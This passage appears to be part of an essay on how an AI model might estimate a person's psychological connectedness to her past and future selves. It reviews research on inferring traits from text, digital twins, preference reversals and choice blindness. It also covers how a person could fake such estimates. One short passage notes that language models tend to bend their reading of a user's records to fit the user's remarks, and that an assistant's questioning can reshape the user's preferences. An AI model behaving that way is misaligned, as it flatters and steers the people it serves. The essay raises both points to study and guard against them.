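With equal weights, the total lies between 0.36 and 0.58. If each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, it lies between 0.27 and 0.69. Under the wider range, Ana could have lost most of her connections to the organiser or kept most of them. Adding the scores for the four kinds of connection also isn't strictly justified, because the trait score measures similarity above the level of strangers, not the share of something she kept.

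The easiest way to improve the estimate is to ask Ana about the five convictions she never mentions. If she still holds three of them, her values score becomes 14/20 = 0.70, and the range with equal weights narrows to 0.40–0.56.

Gaps like these will be common even for people whose assistants have wide access to their records. Two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, can already reach email, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*), and Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). But the records may not show whether Ana stopped writing about unions because she no longer cared or because her employer could read her email. Counting her silence as loss would lower her estimated connectedness to the organiser in both cases, while ignoring it would miss a real loss in the first.

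### Inferring traits and values from text

The study closest to steps 2 and 3 is *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two successive years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. The models scored each year separately on the Big Five personality traits, with the same prompt and ten runs per year.

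When the models read the same posts again, they gave nearly the same scores, with a reliability of at least 0.947 for the ten-run averages. Across the two years, the correlations were lower, ranging from 0.44 for conscientiousness to 0.60 for openness, even after averaging the two models. This is more likely because people post about different things from year to year than because their personalities shift a great deal. The average number of posts also fell from 59 to 35. An assistant could mistake these differences for personality change, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal the error because every run reads the same posts.

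The inferred traits also agreed poorly with the users' own questionnaire answers, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.31. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, which partly explains the poor agreement. Correcting for its low internal consistency raises the correlations to about 0.25 to 0.48. Both models are old, but even a better model couldn't infer conscientiousness from posts that don't show it.

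Estimating connectedness depends more on tracking changes in one person than on telling people apart. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 people record a one-minute diary every day for two or three weeks. Six models scored the transcripts for psychiatric symptoms, and the researchers averaged the scores. These averages correlated with people's own ratings at 0.42 when comparing one person with another, but at only 0.28 when comparing a person's better and worse days. Changes over twenty years may be larger than changes over two weeks, and so easier to detect. Still, a model that can tell Ana from her colleagues may be much worse at detecting how she changed between 30 and 50.

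Models trained for the task may do better than general-purpose ones. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that general-purpose models without special training performed worst at scoring open-ended answers, and that accuracy rose with customisation. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing its accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4's confidence in its trait scores had little to do with their accuracy.

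Values are harder to check, because even trained annotators agree only moderately on which values a text expresses, according to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026). In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) followed 20 people who chatted with an AI companion for a month, then used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The predictions matched the answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. If such a bias is constant, it has little effect on a comparison between two dates. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, so if Ana found a portrait of herself convincing, that would be only weak evidence that it was accurate.

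Agreement between models is weak evidence too. In *Value Faces* (2026), twelve models rated the values that people expressed in 245 conversations, and the models' rankings of each person's values correlated at 0.81 on average. Models could agree that closely just by giving everyone a similar ranking based on what most people value.

### When a new setting looks like a new person

People write differently to a sister, a boss and a group of strangers. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in 1,667 Reddit users, taking three posts from each user, all from different communities. They scored each post on 26 traits, values and motives. Between 72% and 74% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and the rest was between people.

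Harry and colleagues conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as lasting differences do. That is probably too strong, because the within-person figure includes measurement noise, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes, and there was probably a lot of it. The researchers scored each post with both word lists and a language model, and the two methods' scores on the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. They attribute this to differences in calibration, but using a different zero or unit doesn't change a correlation. The profiles the two methods produced were similar in shape, with an average correlation of 0.71, but much of that could be because most posts tend to score high on the same scales and low on the same others.

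Whether context or noise causes the variation within a person makes little difference for the assistant. If about 27% of the variation on a given scale is between people, two posts by the same person in different communities correlate at about 0.27 on that scale. Comparing one message from each age would therefore make almost anyone seem greatly changed. Averaging many posts reduces this problem. By the standard formula for combining measurements, the average of 20 posts from different communities would correlate at about 0.88 with the average of 20 others.

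But averaging can't help if Ana wrote in different settings at 30 and at 50. *From direct scoring to cue integration* warns that diaries, social media posts, interviews and workplace assessments are not interchangeable, because people say different things in each. The best comparison is therefore between records of the same kind, such as her messages to her sister at both ages. If there are no such records, the assistant has to estimate the effect of the setting from a year in which Ana used both the earlier and the later one, as in the example with her work emails.

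### Simulations of individuals

A language model can also use everything known about someone to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. An assistant could build one twin from Ana's records at 30 and another from her records at 50, ask both the same questions, and count how often their answers match.

The best-known simulations come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a model then used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were themselves. The first version reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. Park and colleagues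 have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation predicts people's answers 92% as accurately as people repeat their own. Always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. By a stricter measure, the simulation covers about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. Knowing the individual therefore improved the predictions, but not in economic games with real money, where simulations based on interviews did no better than those based on demographics.

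Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full data, 0.746 with only demographics and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. These twins ran on GPT-4.1, but other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

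In contrast, the simulated Big Five scores in the revised interview study correlated with real ones at 0.86. The two figures aren't comparable, because Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question, which tests whether the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. They point out that the original interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, so a simulation can also score higher by predicting which answers are usually high. The revised Big Five figure seems to have the same weakness, since simulations based only on demographics reached 0.73 even though their errors were as large as those from guessing the average for everyone.

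Twins also tend to resemble each other too much. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average the twins were closer to a twin with no personal data than to the people they imitated. Richer data and a newer model reduce this problem. Park and colleagues' best simulations varied 87% as much as the real people, compared with 70% for simulations given only demographics. The best simulations also matched the real person more often than they matched a generic simulation.

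Pulling scores towards the average makes two selves look more alike than they are. Suppose Ana was 1 standard deviation above average on universalism at 30 and is 0.5 below it at 50. If a model moves every score 60% of the way to the average, it will put her at 0.4 above and 0.2 below, and so estimate a change of 0.6 instead of 1.5. Stereotypes can have the opposite effect. If the model pulls its estimates from one set of records towards the typical young nurse and from the other towards the typical manager, it adds the difference between nurses and managers to Ana's actual change.

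In Park and colleagues' study, simulations built from demographics gave the same answers as a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. Raw agreement between two twins is therefore almost meaningless. If Ana's two twins agreed on 75% of questions, the assistant would have to compare that figure with the agreement between twins of strangers, and between two twins built from the same year of her life.

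No published test of this kind covers how one person changes over decades. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme for AI copies of personalities, describes the original interview study as the strongest evidence but notes that it isn't longitudinal. The data for a better test exist. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds twins from household panels, which are surveys of the same people over years that record changes in their lives. Researchers could make one twin of each person from an early wave of the survey and another from a late wave, then check whether the twins differ where the person's real answers do.

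### Keeping up with a person who changes

Assistants also need to detect when an old preference no longer holds. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. The model has to pick the reply she would now want from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

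The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, all 25 were slightly biased toward the old one, choosing it 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

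Newer models still have trouble with changed preferences. On 200 questions about them, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving the models only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models had trouble working out what the life event implied, not finding it. A model that misses changes would count lost preferences as kept and so overestimate connectedness.

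But a good score on this test could also be a warning sign for the assistant, because a model scores well by inferring a new preference from a promotion, which is close to stereotyping. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Only 17.5% of the events these people had planned were followed by large changes in two to five of the six preferences they had linked to the event. The assistant should treat Ana's promotion as a reason to look for changes, and count a change only when her later words or actions show it.

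Preferences can also become outdated without any dramatic event. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the best system at tracking such changes, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, scored 79.9% but still used an outdated preference 25.7% of the time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that assistants that keep their notes in files applied preferences from one context in others where they didn't belong. An assistant that does this could mistake Ana's curt style with suppliers for a general change in temperament.

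A system that gets better at these tests could destroy the evidence needed to estimate connectedness. *DynamicMem* (2026), which tests memory systems on 3 to 15 months of app logs, rewards a system only when it replaces outdated information about the user. That makes sense for choosing a workout, but a system that overwrote Ana's values whenever they changed would lose the values from age 30 that it needs for comparison. The assistant has to keep the old entries with their dates and mark them as superseded.

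### Forecasting a self that has left no records

No later records exist for the executive and the nurse of 70, so the assistant can only predict what they would contain. It could simulate each future many times, score every simulated woman against Ana at 50, and report how the scores spread out. The spread matters as much as the average, because a forecast of 0.5 could mean that Ana will almost certainly keep about half of her connections, or that she is equally likely to keep 20% or 80% of them.

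To make such a forecast testable, the assistant should break it into statements that someone can check later, give each a probability, and store them where nobody can edit them. One statement might be "At 70, Ana will agree that nobody should go without treatment because they cannot pay." Ana answers the corresponding questions at 70, before seeing the forecasts. A common way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means the forecasts were more accurate.

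Suppose the assistant gave each of Ana's ten convictions a 0.8 probability of lasting, and seven did. Its Brier score would be (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64)/10 = 0.22, where lower is better. Someone who was certain that nothing would change would score 0.30. But if studies had shown that people keep about 70% of such convictions, a forecast of 0.7 for every item would score 0.21 without using any information about Ana, so the assistant's score of 0.22 may not mean that it learned anything about her.

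A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 come true. Ten related convictions from one woman are too few to check this, so the assistant's makers would have to pool results from many users. Ana will also take only one of the two paths, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. Even for the path she takes, the assistant's advice could help make its forecast come true. That would improve its Brier score without showing that it could have predicted her convictions if it hadn't influenced them.

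Researchers could run a first test without waiting twenty years. In Li and colleagues' study, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences in each of seven surveys over thirteen weeks, and each time predicted their own ratings in every later survey. A model could make the same predictions from the earlier surveys, and researchers could compare its errors with the errors in people's own predictions and in a forecast of no change. Thirteen weeks is short, but if a model can't beat those forecasts over weeks, the test gives no reason to trust it over decades.

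Household panels allow longer tests. Researchers could give a model someone's answers up to 2006, have it predict the person's answers in 2026, and check the predictions immediately. The main risk is that a current model's training data covers the years in between. The model might predict that a respondent's view of public health changed in 2020 because its training data includes the pandemic, whereas an assistant forecasting Ana's next twenty years has no data about what will happen in them. A model trained only on text from before 2006 would avoid this problem, but it would have far less to learn from and would probably forecast worse than a current model could.

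## Whether the estimate depends on how the person is questioned

If Ana's current ratings, choices and behaviour indicate different values, comparing a rating from one decade with a choice from another could measure the difference between the methods instead of how much she has changed.

### Choices and prices that disagree

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, compares it to weighing. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each on its own, and both methods give the same order. Theories of rational choice assume the same is true of preferences.

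Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets to test whether people's preferences stay the same when the question changes. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal. In the main experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

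Participants rated their preferences as fairly strong even when they went on to reverse them, so they weren't choosing at random between bets they liked equally. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. Choosing has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

Lichtenstein and Slovic report an interview with a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. He had also priced the safer bet at 400 points every time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Choosing and pricing each ranked the bets consistently, but in opposite orders. Repeating either question alone helps to estimate random error, but it would not have revealed this conflict.

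The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Slovic reports a later experiment in which failures of procedure invariance accounted for 90% of reversals and circular preferences for only 10%.

The same problem occurs outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of people preferred cleaner air to a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler than those for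 wanting a better computer. Ana might likewise favour poor patients when she chooses a priority but shorter waiting lists when she divides up a budget.

### Preferences built during questioning

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering rather than recall one they already have, especially when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar. A question about whether to emigrate at 50 fits this description, unlike a question about whether Ana likes tea.

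If Ana at 30 had never ranked free treatment against her own job security until the assistant asked, there may have been no ranking to keep or lose, which is a problem for estimating connectedness. She could still have kept a tendency to work out the same answer from the same reasons. An assistant could look for that tendency by asking her to explain her answers at both ages, if her explanations give her real reasons. Choice-blindness experiments are a reason to doubt that they do.

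### Defending answers they never gave

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly change someone's answer and see whether the person notices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to want to permit it. Participants read their answers aloud and explained them. They corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

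*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trick used on 113 voters during a Swedish election campaign. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% endorsed a summary score that put them in the opposing political camp. Afterwards, 10% switched from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other, while a control group barely changed.

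Detection rates vary a good deal between studies. Participants in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* corrected 58.4% of altered political answers. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people detected 40%, and nobody who began with a preferred presidential candidate changed their voting intention. Participants in the Argentine study were also less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

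In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants' attitudes were still shifted towards the altered answers a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for these answers than among those who had only confirmed them.

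An assistant could accidentally run this experiment on Ana by summarising her old view wrongly, for example by telling her, "In 2016 you thought managers should decide staffing levels." She might accept the summary, defend the view and believe it more strongly the following week. The assistant should therefore ask for her present view before mentioning the old one, and then show her the exact words she used in 2016.

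People may notice more than these studies suggest. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and then showed them the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once, but 92% either at once or in a later test. Their pupils also widened during swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Nine of the ten people who said nothing during the task had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

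Photographs shown for five seconds are easier to recognise than a position on a rating scale, so 92% is probably too high for moral answers. The lasting shift that Strandberg and colleagues found doesn't prove that people failed to notice their answers had been altered, because arguing for a position can change attitudes even in a role play. For the assistant, silent disagreement is nearly as bad as a failure to notice, because if Ana lets a wrong summary pass to be polite, it still enters the record as her view.

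### The case for stable preferences

Some psychologists think stable preferences lie behind the conflicting answers. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences* (1995), Mellers, Weber and colleagues argue that the values people place on outcomes stay the same from task to task, while the strategies or weights they use to combine those values change. If so, better models of each task could recover the stable values.

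In an invented example, Ana scores one hospital policy 8 for its effect on poor patients and 3 for its effect on waiting times. She scores a second policy 4 and 8. If choosing between them leads her to weight poor patients at 0.6 and waiting times at 0.4, the policies get 6.0 and 5.6, so she prefers the first. If rating each policy separately reverses the weights, they get 5.0 and 6.4, so she prefers the second, even though her scores for the individual effects have not changed.

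Slovic reports that reversals also disappeared in experimental markets where people made repeated choices, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have learned to express preferences they already had, or they may only have learned to be consistent, which would have saved them money whether or not they had such preferences.

Strandberg and colleagues cite a long-term survey in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. This is good evidence that something lasts, but answers to one repeated question can be stable even if another kind of question would get different answers.

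If the distortions are regular, as Mellers and colleagues hold, the assistant can estimate them from people who answered in both ways and correct for them. But in the example, the part of Ana's values that varies with the task is how she trades patients against waiting times. For More, a value's power to override others is a sign that it is central, so the correction leaves uncertain one of the things that matter most for connectedness.

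### When a change of method looks like a change in Ana

Suppose Ana rated her values in 2016, and in 2026 the assistant infers her values from the trade-offs she makes. The two sets overlap by 0.55, so she seems to have lost 45% of what she valued.

Suppose the archive also contains choices from 2016 and Ana fills in the old rating form again. The overlap is 0.80 when both dates use ratings and 0.75 when both use choices. The average loss is then 22.5%, so half of the apparent change came from switching methods.

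The same-method figures can also be too high. If Ana has always rated compassion highly because she thinks a nurse should, the habit raises the overlap between her ratings without showing that she cares. The assistant can correct for the difference between methods as it did for different kinds of writing, by comparing her ratings with her choices in the same year. If they overlap at 0.70 in 2026, dividing 0.55 by 0.70 gives 0.79, close to the same-method figures. This correction assumes that the methods differed as much in 2016 and that the difference reduces the overlap proportionally.

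### Separating the person from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which shows how far scores depend on the method. Researchers measure at least two traits in the same people by at least two methods, then compare the correlations. These are invented results for a group of nurses:

| Measurements compared | Correlation |
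|---|---|
| Concern for poor patients: ratings and choices | 0.55 |
| Ambition: ratings and choices | 0.50 |
| Concern and ambition, both from ratings | 0.35 |
| Concern and ambition, both from choices | 0.30 |
| Concern from one method, ambition from the other | 0.10 |

Correlations for the same trait across methods should be high, and higher than all the others. These correlations meet both conditions, but concern and ambition correlate much more strongly when measured by the same method, perhaps because some nurses rate everything highly. If the two sets of ratings had correlated at 0.60, they might have reflected how nurses use rating scales more than what nurses value.

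Researchers can also split the variation in scores by source. Suppose 50% comes from lasting differences between people, 10% from a method raising or lowering everyone's score equally, 25% from people reacting differently to each method, and 15% from random error. The equal shift doesn't affect correlations across people, so two measurements by the same method correlate at (50 + 25)/(50 + 25 + 15) = 0.83, and two by different methods at 50/90 = 0.56. Averaging many repeated answers would remove the random error, but the correlation between methods would rise only to 50/75 = 0.67.

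A shift that is the same for everyone also matters when the assistant is measuring only Ana. If choices make everyone look 10 points less compassionate than ratings do, switching from ratings to choices makes her appear to have lost 10 points of compassion. The assistant can estimate the average shift from other people's data and subtract it. It can estimate how the methods affect Ana in particular only by using both on her several times in the same period.

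### A pass-or-fail test

The assistant can turn this into a test of connectedness by asking whether its ordering of time intervals or possible futures survives a change of method. It makes every comparison twice, once with ratings at both ends and once with choices at both ends. For the executive and the nurse of 70, it has to forecast the ratings and the choices. Suppose it gets these results and treats any difference under 0.05 as undecided:

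| Compared with Ana at 50 | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ana at 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The executive at 70 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| The nurse at 70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The comparison of Ana's past selves passes, because ratings and choices both put Ana at 40 closer to her than Ana at 30. The comparison of her possible futures fails, because the nurse is closer by ratings but the executive is closer by choices. The assistant should then tell Ana that it cannot say which woman is closer to her. Averaging the two methods would only hide this disagreement by putting the executive ahead, 0.585 to 0.57.

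If two methods agree for one user, that is only weak evidence that they measure connectedness. Two methods that ranked selves at random would agree on the order of two selves half the time, and on the order of three one time in six. The assistant's makers should therefore run the test on many users and trust a type of comparison only if the methods agree far more often than chance would predict. At least one method should use behaviour, since two kinds of self-description could agree because both reflect how Ana likes to see herself.

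Passing the test supports only the order of the estimates. Weights proportional to the estimates would still depend on the method, since Ana at 40 would get 1.33 times the weight of Ana at 30 using ratings, but 1.5 times using choices.

### What an AI adds

Differences in how the models questioned a person remain even when one model rescores all the records. An assistant in 2016 might have asked Ana to choose between patients and budgets, while its replacement holds long, open conversations. Her replies will always reflect how she was questioned. If the older system kept only its own summaries, a newer one can't even rescore her words. The remedy is to keep the original text and ask her some of the old questions again in exactly the same words.

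The wording of the scoring prompt also matters. A model asked to look for signs that Ana "still cares" about patients may find more of those signs than one asked to look for signs that she "has stopped caring". The assistant should treat each wording and each model version as another method in the test. Five wordings and three model versions would give fifteen estimates. If the nurse scored higher in eight of them, the ranking would be little better than chance.

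Language models also tend to agree with their users. If Ana says she is a completely different woman now, a model may interpret ambiguous diary entries to fit her remark. Scoring the same entries with and without the remark would measure its effect. The remark can count as her own judgement of connectedness, but it shouldn't also affect the scores for her values and traits.

The hardest effect to remove is the conversation's influence on Ana herself. Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting a preference changes how it forms. In their model, the way an assistant frames a question helps determine what the person will want next. They propose comparing the person's expected preferences under the assistant with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limiting both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over time.

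If early questions about poor patients raised Ana's concern by 0.05 above the baseline and the gap lasted twenty years, the yearly gaps would add up to 1.0, even though the assistant influenced her only at the start. Adding the gaps seems right if the worry is that she lives with altered values, but not if the worry is how often the assistant interferes.

Nobody can observe what Ana would have been like if she had never had an assistant. The assistant's makers could estimate the average effect by randomly varying how often they question different users, but they would still have to question the comparison group at the end. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget open.

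### Conversations with a future self

An assistant might help Ana choose between her two futures by letting her talk to a simulated executive and a simulated nurse. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested something similar on 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 undecided between two options, such as medicine and engineering. Some talked for at least seven minutes to AI avatars of themselves thirty years older, with aged faces and cloned voices. The avatars described lives that had turned out well. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

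| Avatars | Outcome | With avatars | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both options | Moved to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, plus a new option from the AI | Chose the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The results for single avatars fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the other two results met it. With about 38 people in each group, all the figures are imprecise. The result for the new option is also less striking than it looks, because nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. A fairer comparison would have included people who read the same suggestion in a written sentence.

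Showing people both sides changed their views. If Ana met both simulated women, her later choice would partly reflect how well the AI had portrayed them, so the assistant could not treat it as a neutral measure of her values.

The study also measured future self-continuity, or how similar, vivid and positive people's future selves seem to them. It rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. In the control group, the average went from 3.80 to 4.16, nearly half a standard deviation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that structured thinking about the future strengthens the felt connection, though answering the same questions twice might also have contributed. Either way, the assistant should record Ana's rating before she starts to explore her options, and should not treat a later rise as evidence that she will change less.

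### Which connections are least exposed

The way Ana is questioned has the least effect on evidence of what she did without prompting, because no question produced those actions. A dated record that she spent her Saturdays at the clinic stays the same whether the assistant later asks her for ratings or choices. Questioning has more effect on her reasons for going, since she might give reasons that fit what the assistant seems to believe.

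A probe test protects memories fairly well, because a wrong detail remains wrong however the assistant asks, though Ana's total still depends on how much help she gets. Memories without a record to check against are much more vulnerable to the way she is questioned. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that participants in a memory experiment accepted 39% of the changes researchers had made to their own answers. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, and a significant minority came to believe it after initially denying it.

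Values and attitudes are the most easily affected by how the person is questioned, though some more than others. In the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, people were more likely to notice that an answer had been reversed when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but even with the most extreme ratings they missed nearly a third of the reversals. In the Swedish election study, about half of those whose voting intention didn't change said they had relied on their ideological identity or how they had voted before. A conviction that Ana has acted on for years may be similarly hard to shift, but her answer to a new question about how much of the hospital's budget should go to free treatment could depend almost entirely on how the assistant words it.

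## How a person could manipulate the estimate, and what would prevent it

Even an honest person's answers vary with the wording of the question. Once an estimate of connectedness determines what happens to Ana's money, she also has a reason to answer dishonestly.

### Who gains from a false estimate

If low connectedness cancels old instructions, a low estimate gets Ana the clinic's money back. At 30, she would have wanted a high estimate, because binding her looked more reasonable if she seemed likely to stay the same until 60.

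Whether a person gains by exaggerating or understating the resemblance also depends on the rule. An assistant that reasoned like the Russian's wife in Parfit's example would release Ana only if she were still closely connected to the organiser, so Ana would have to exaggerate the resemblance.

Suppose the assistant divides 100,000 between Ana at 50 and Ana at 70. If x is the share she spends now and c is her connectedness to herself at 70, it maximises

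ln(x) + c ln(1 − x).

The logarithms mean that extra money matters less to a self who already has a lot. At the best split, moving a little money in either direction gains nothing, so 1/x = c/(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(1 + c). If c is 0.6, Ana gets 62,500 now. If she convinces the assistant that c is 0.2, she gets 83,333.

Whether she wants that depends on how much she cares about the woman of 70. Let k be her own concern for that woman, so that she judges each split by ln(x) + k ln(1 − x). True connectedness is 0.6 in both rows of this table, and figures closer to zero are better for her:

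| Ana's concern, k | She tells the truth (c = 0.6) | She lies (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.06 | −1.26 |
| 0.2 | −0.67 | −0.54 |

If her concern equals her connectedness, she already likes the honest split best, so lying makes her worse off. If her concern is only 0.2, the lie is worth as much to her as having about 11,000 more to divide honestly. A woman with a concern of 1 would lie in the other direction, because she wants an even split and the honest estimate leaves only 37,500 for her old age. The incentive to lie therefore comes from the gap between concern and connectedness, not from low connectedness alone.

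Such gaps are probably common, since felt connectedness and patience correlated at only 0.29 in Bartels and Urminsky's data. The assistant could remove Ana's incentive to falsify the estimate by setting c equal to her own concern. But then nothing would protect the woman of 70 from a present self who cares little about her, which is the imprudence Parfit wanted to condemn. The estimate makes a difference only when it overrides what Ana wants, which is also when she has a reason to falsify it.

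### What Ana could fake

Psychologists have studied faked questionnaires mainly in job applicants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) reviews earlier evidence. When researchers told people to fake, scores rose by 0.50 standard deviations in studies that compared different groups and 0.70 in studies that compared the same people with and without the instruction. Real applicants scored 0.30, 0.53 or 0.70 standard deviations higher than non-applicants, depending on the meta-analysis. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combines 20 studies of people who answered both as applicants and with little at stake, and also finds moderately higher scores when a job depended on the answers.

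On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, faking a score by 0.70 standard deviations moves it 7 points. That is less than the 12.4 points Ana's score must move before the assistant can call the change reliable. Averaging four sets of answers reduces random error and lowers the threshold to 6.2 points. But if Ana fakes all four by the same amount in the same direction, the average still moves 7 points, and the assistant would call the faked change reliable.

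Those applicants wanted to look good, but Ana wants to look different from herself at 30. This may be easier, because she can reread her old answers and contradict them. Her goal also weakens the usual remedy, the forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people choose between equally flattering statements. In one study that Martínez and Salgado cite, the effect of faking was 0.26 standard deviations on a forced-choice test and 0.96 on an ordinary one. But even if "I stand up for my colleagues" and "I plan ahead" are equally flattering, Ana may know which one she would have chosen at 30 and pick the other.

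She could also get a language model to answer for her. In *Can a computer outfake a human*, Phillips and Robie tested four early chatbots. Most of them faked an easy personality test at least as well as people do, but had more trouble with a harder one. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT without coaching did not consistently beat 100 working adults. Both results probably understate the problem, since Ana could give a much newer model her whole archive and ask for answers that fit a gradual change of heart.

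Staging messages takes more effort, though often not much. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how hard it is to fake phone behaviour in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them money to change particular habits. For each cent offered, people sent about 24 more texts but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming, and simple measures such as average call length were easier to manipulate than complex ones such as how much call length varied. This pattern suggests that Ana's own messages about having lost interest in the union are weak evidence. A friend's complaint that she never comes to meetings any more is stronger, because she would need the friend's help to stage it.

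She could also delete records. In the earlier example, she still voiced 11 of 20 convictions from age 30. If she deleted the old evidence of five that she still holds, the assistant would find 6 out of 15, and the retained share would fall from 0.55 to 0.40. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) analyses how someone can influence which evidence a decision-maker recalls. If any single piece would settle the question, manipulation can only change the chance that the decision-maker recalls nothing. The effect can be large when there are few memories, but is very small when there are many. Deletion should work similarly. If Ana overlooks 5% of the relevant messages, she has an 86% chance of removing all the evidence of a conviction she mentioned three times, and almost no chance if she mentioned it 300 times.

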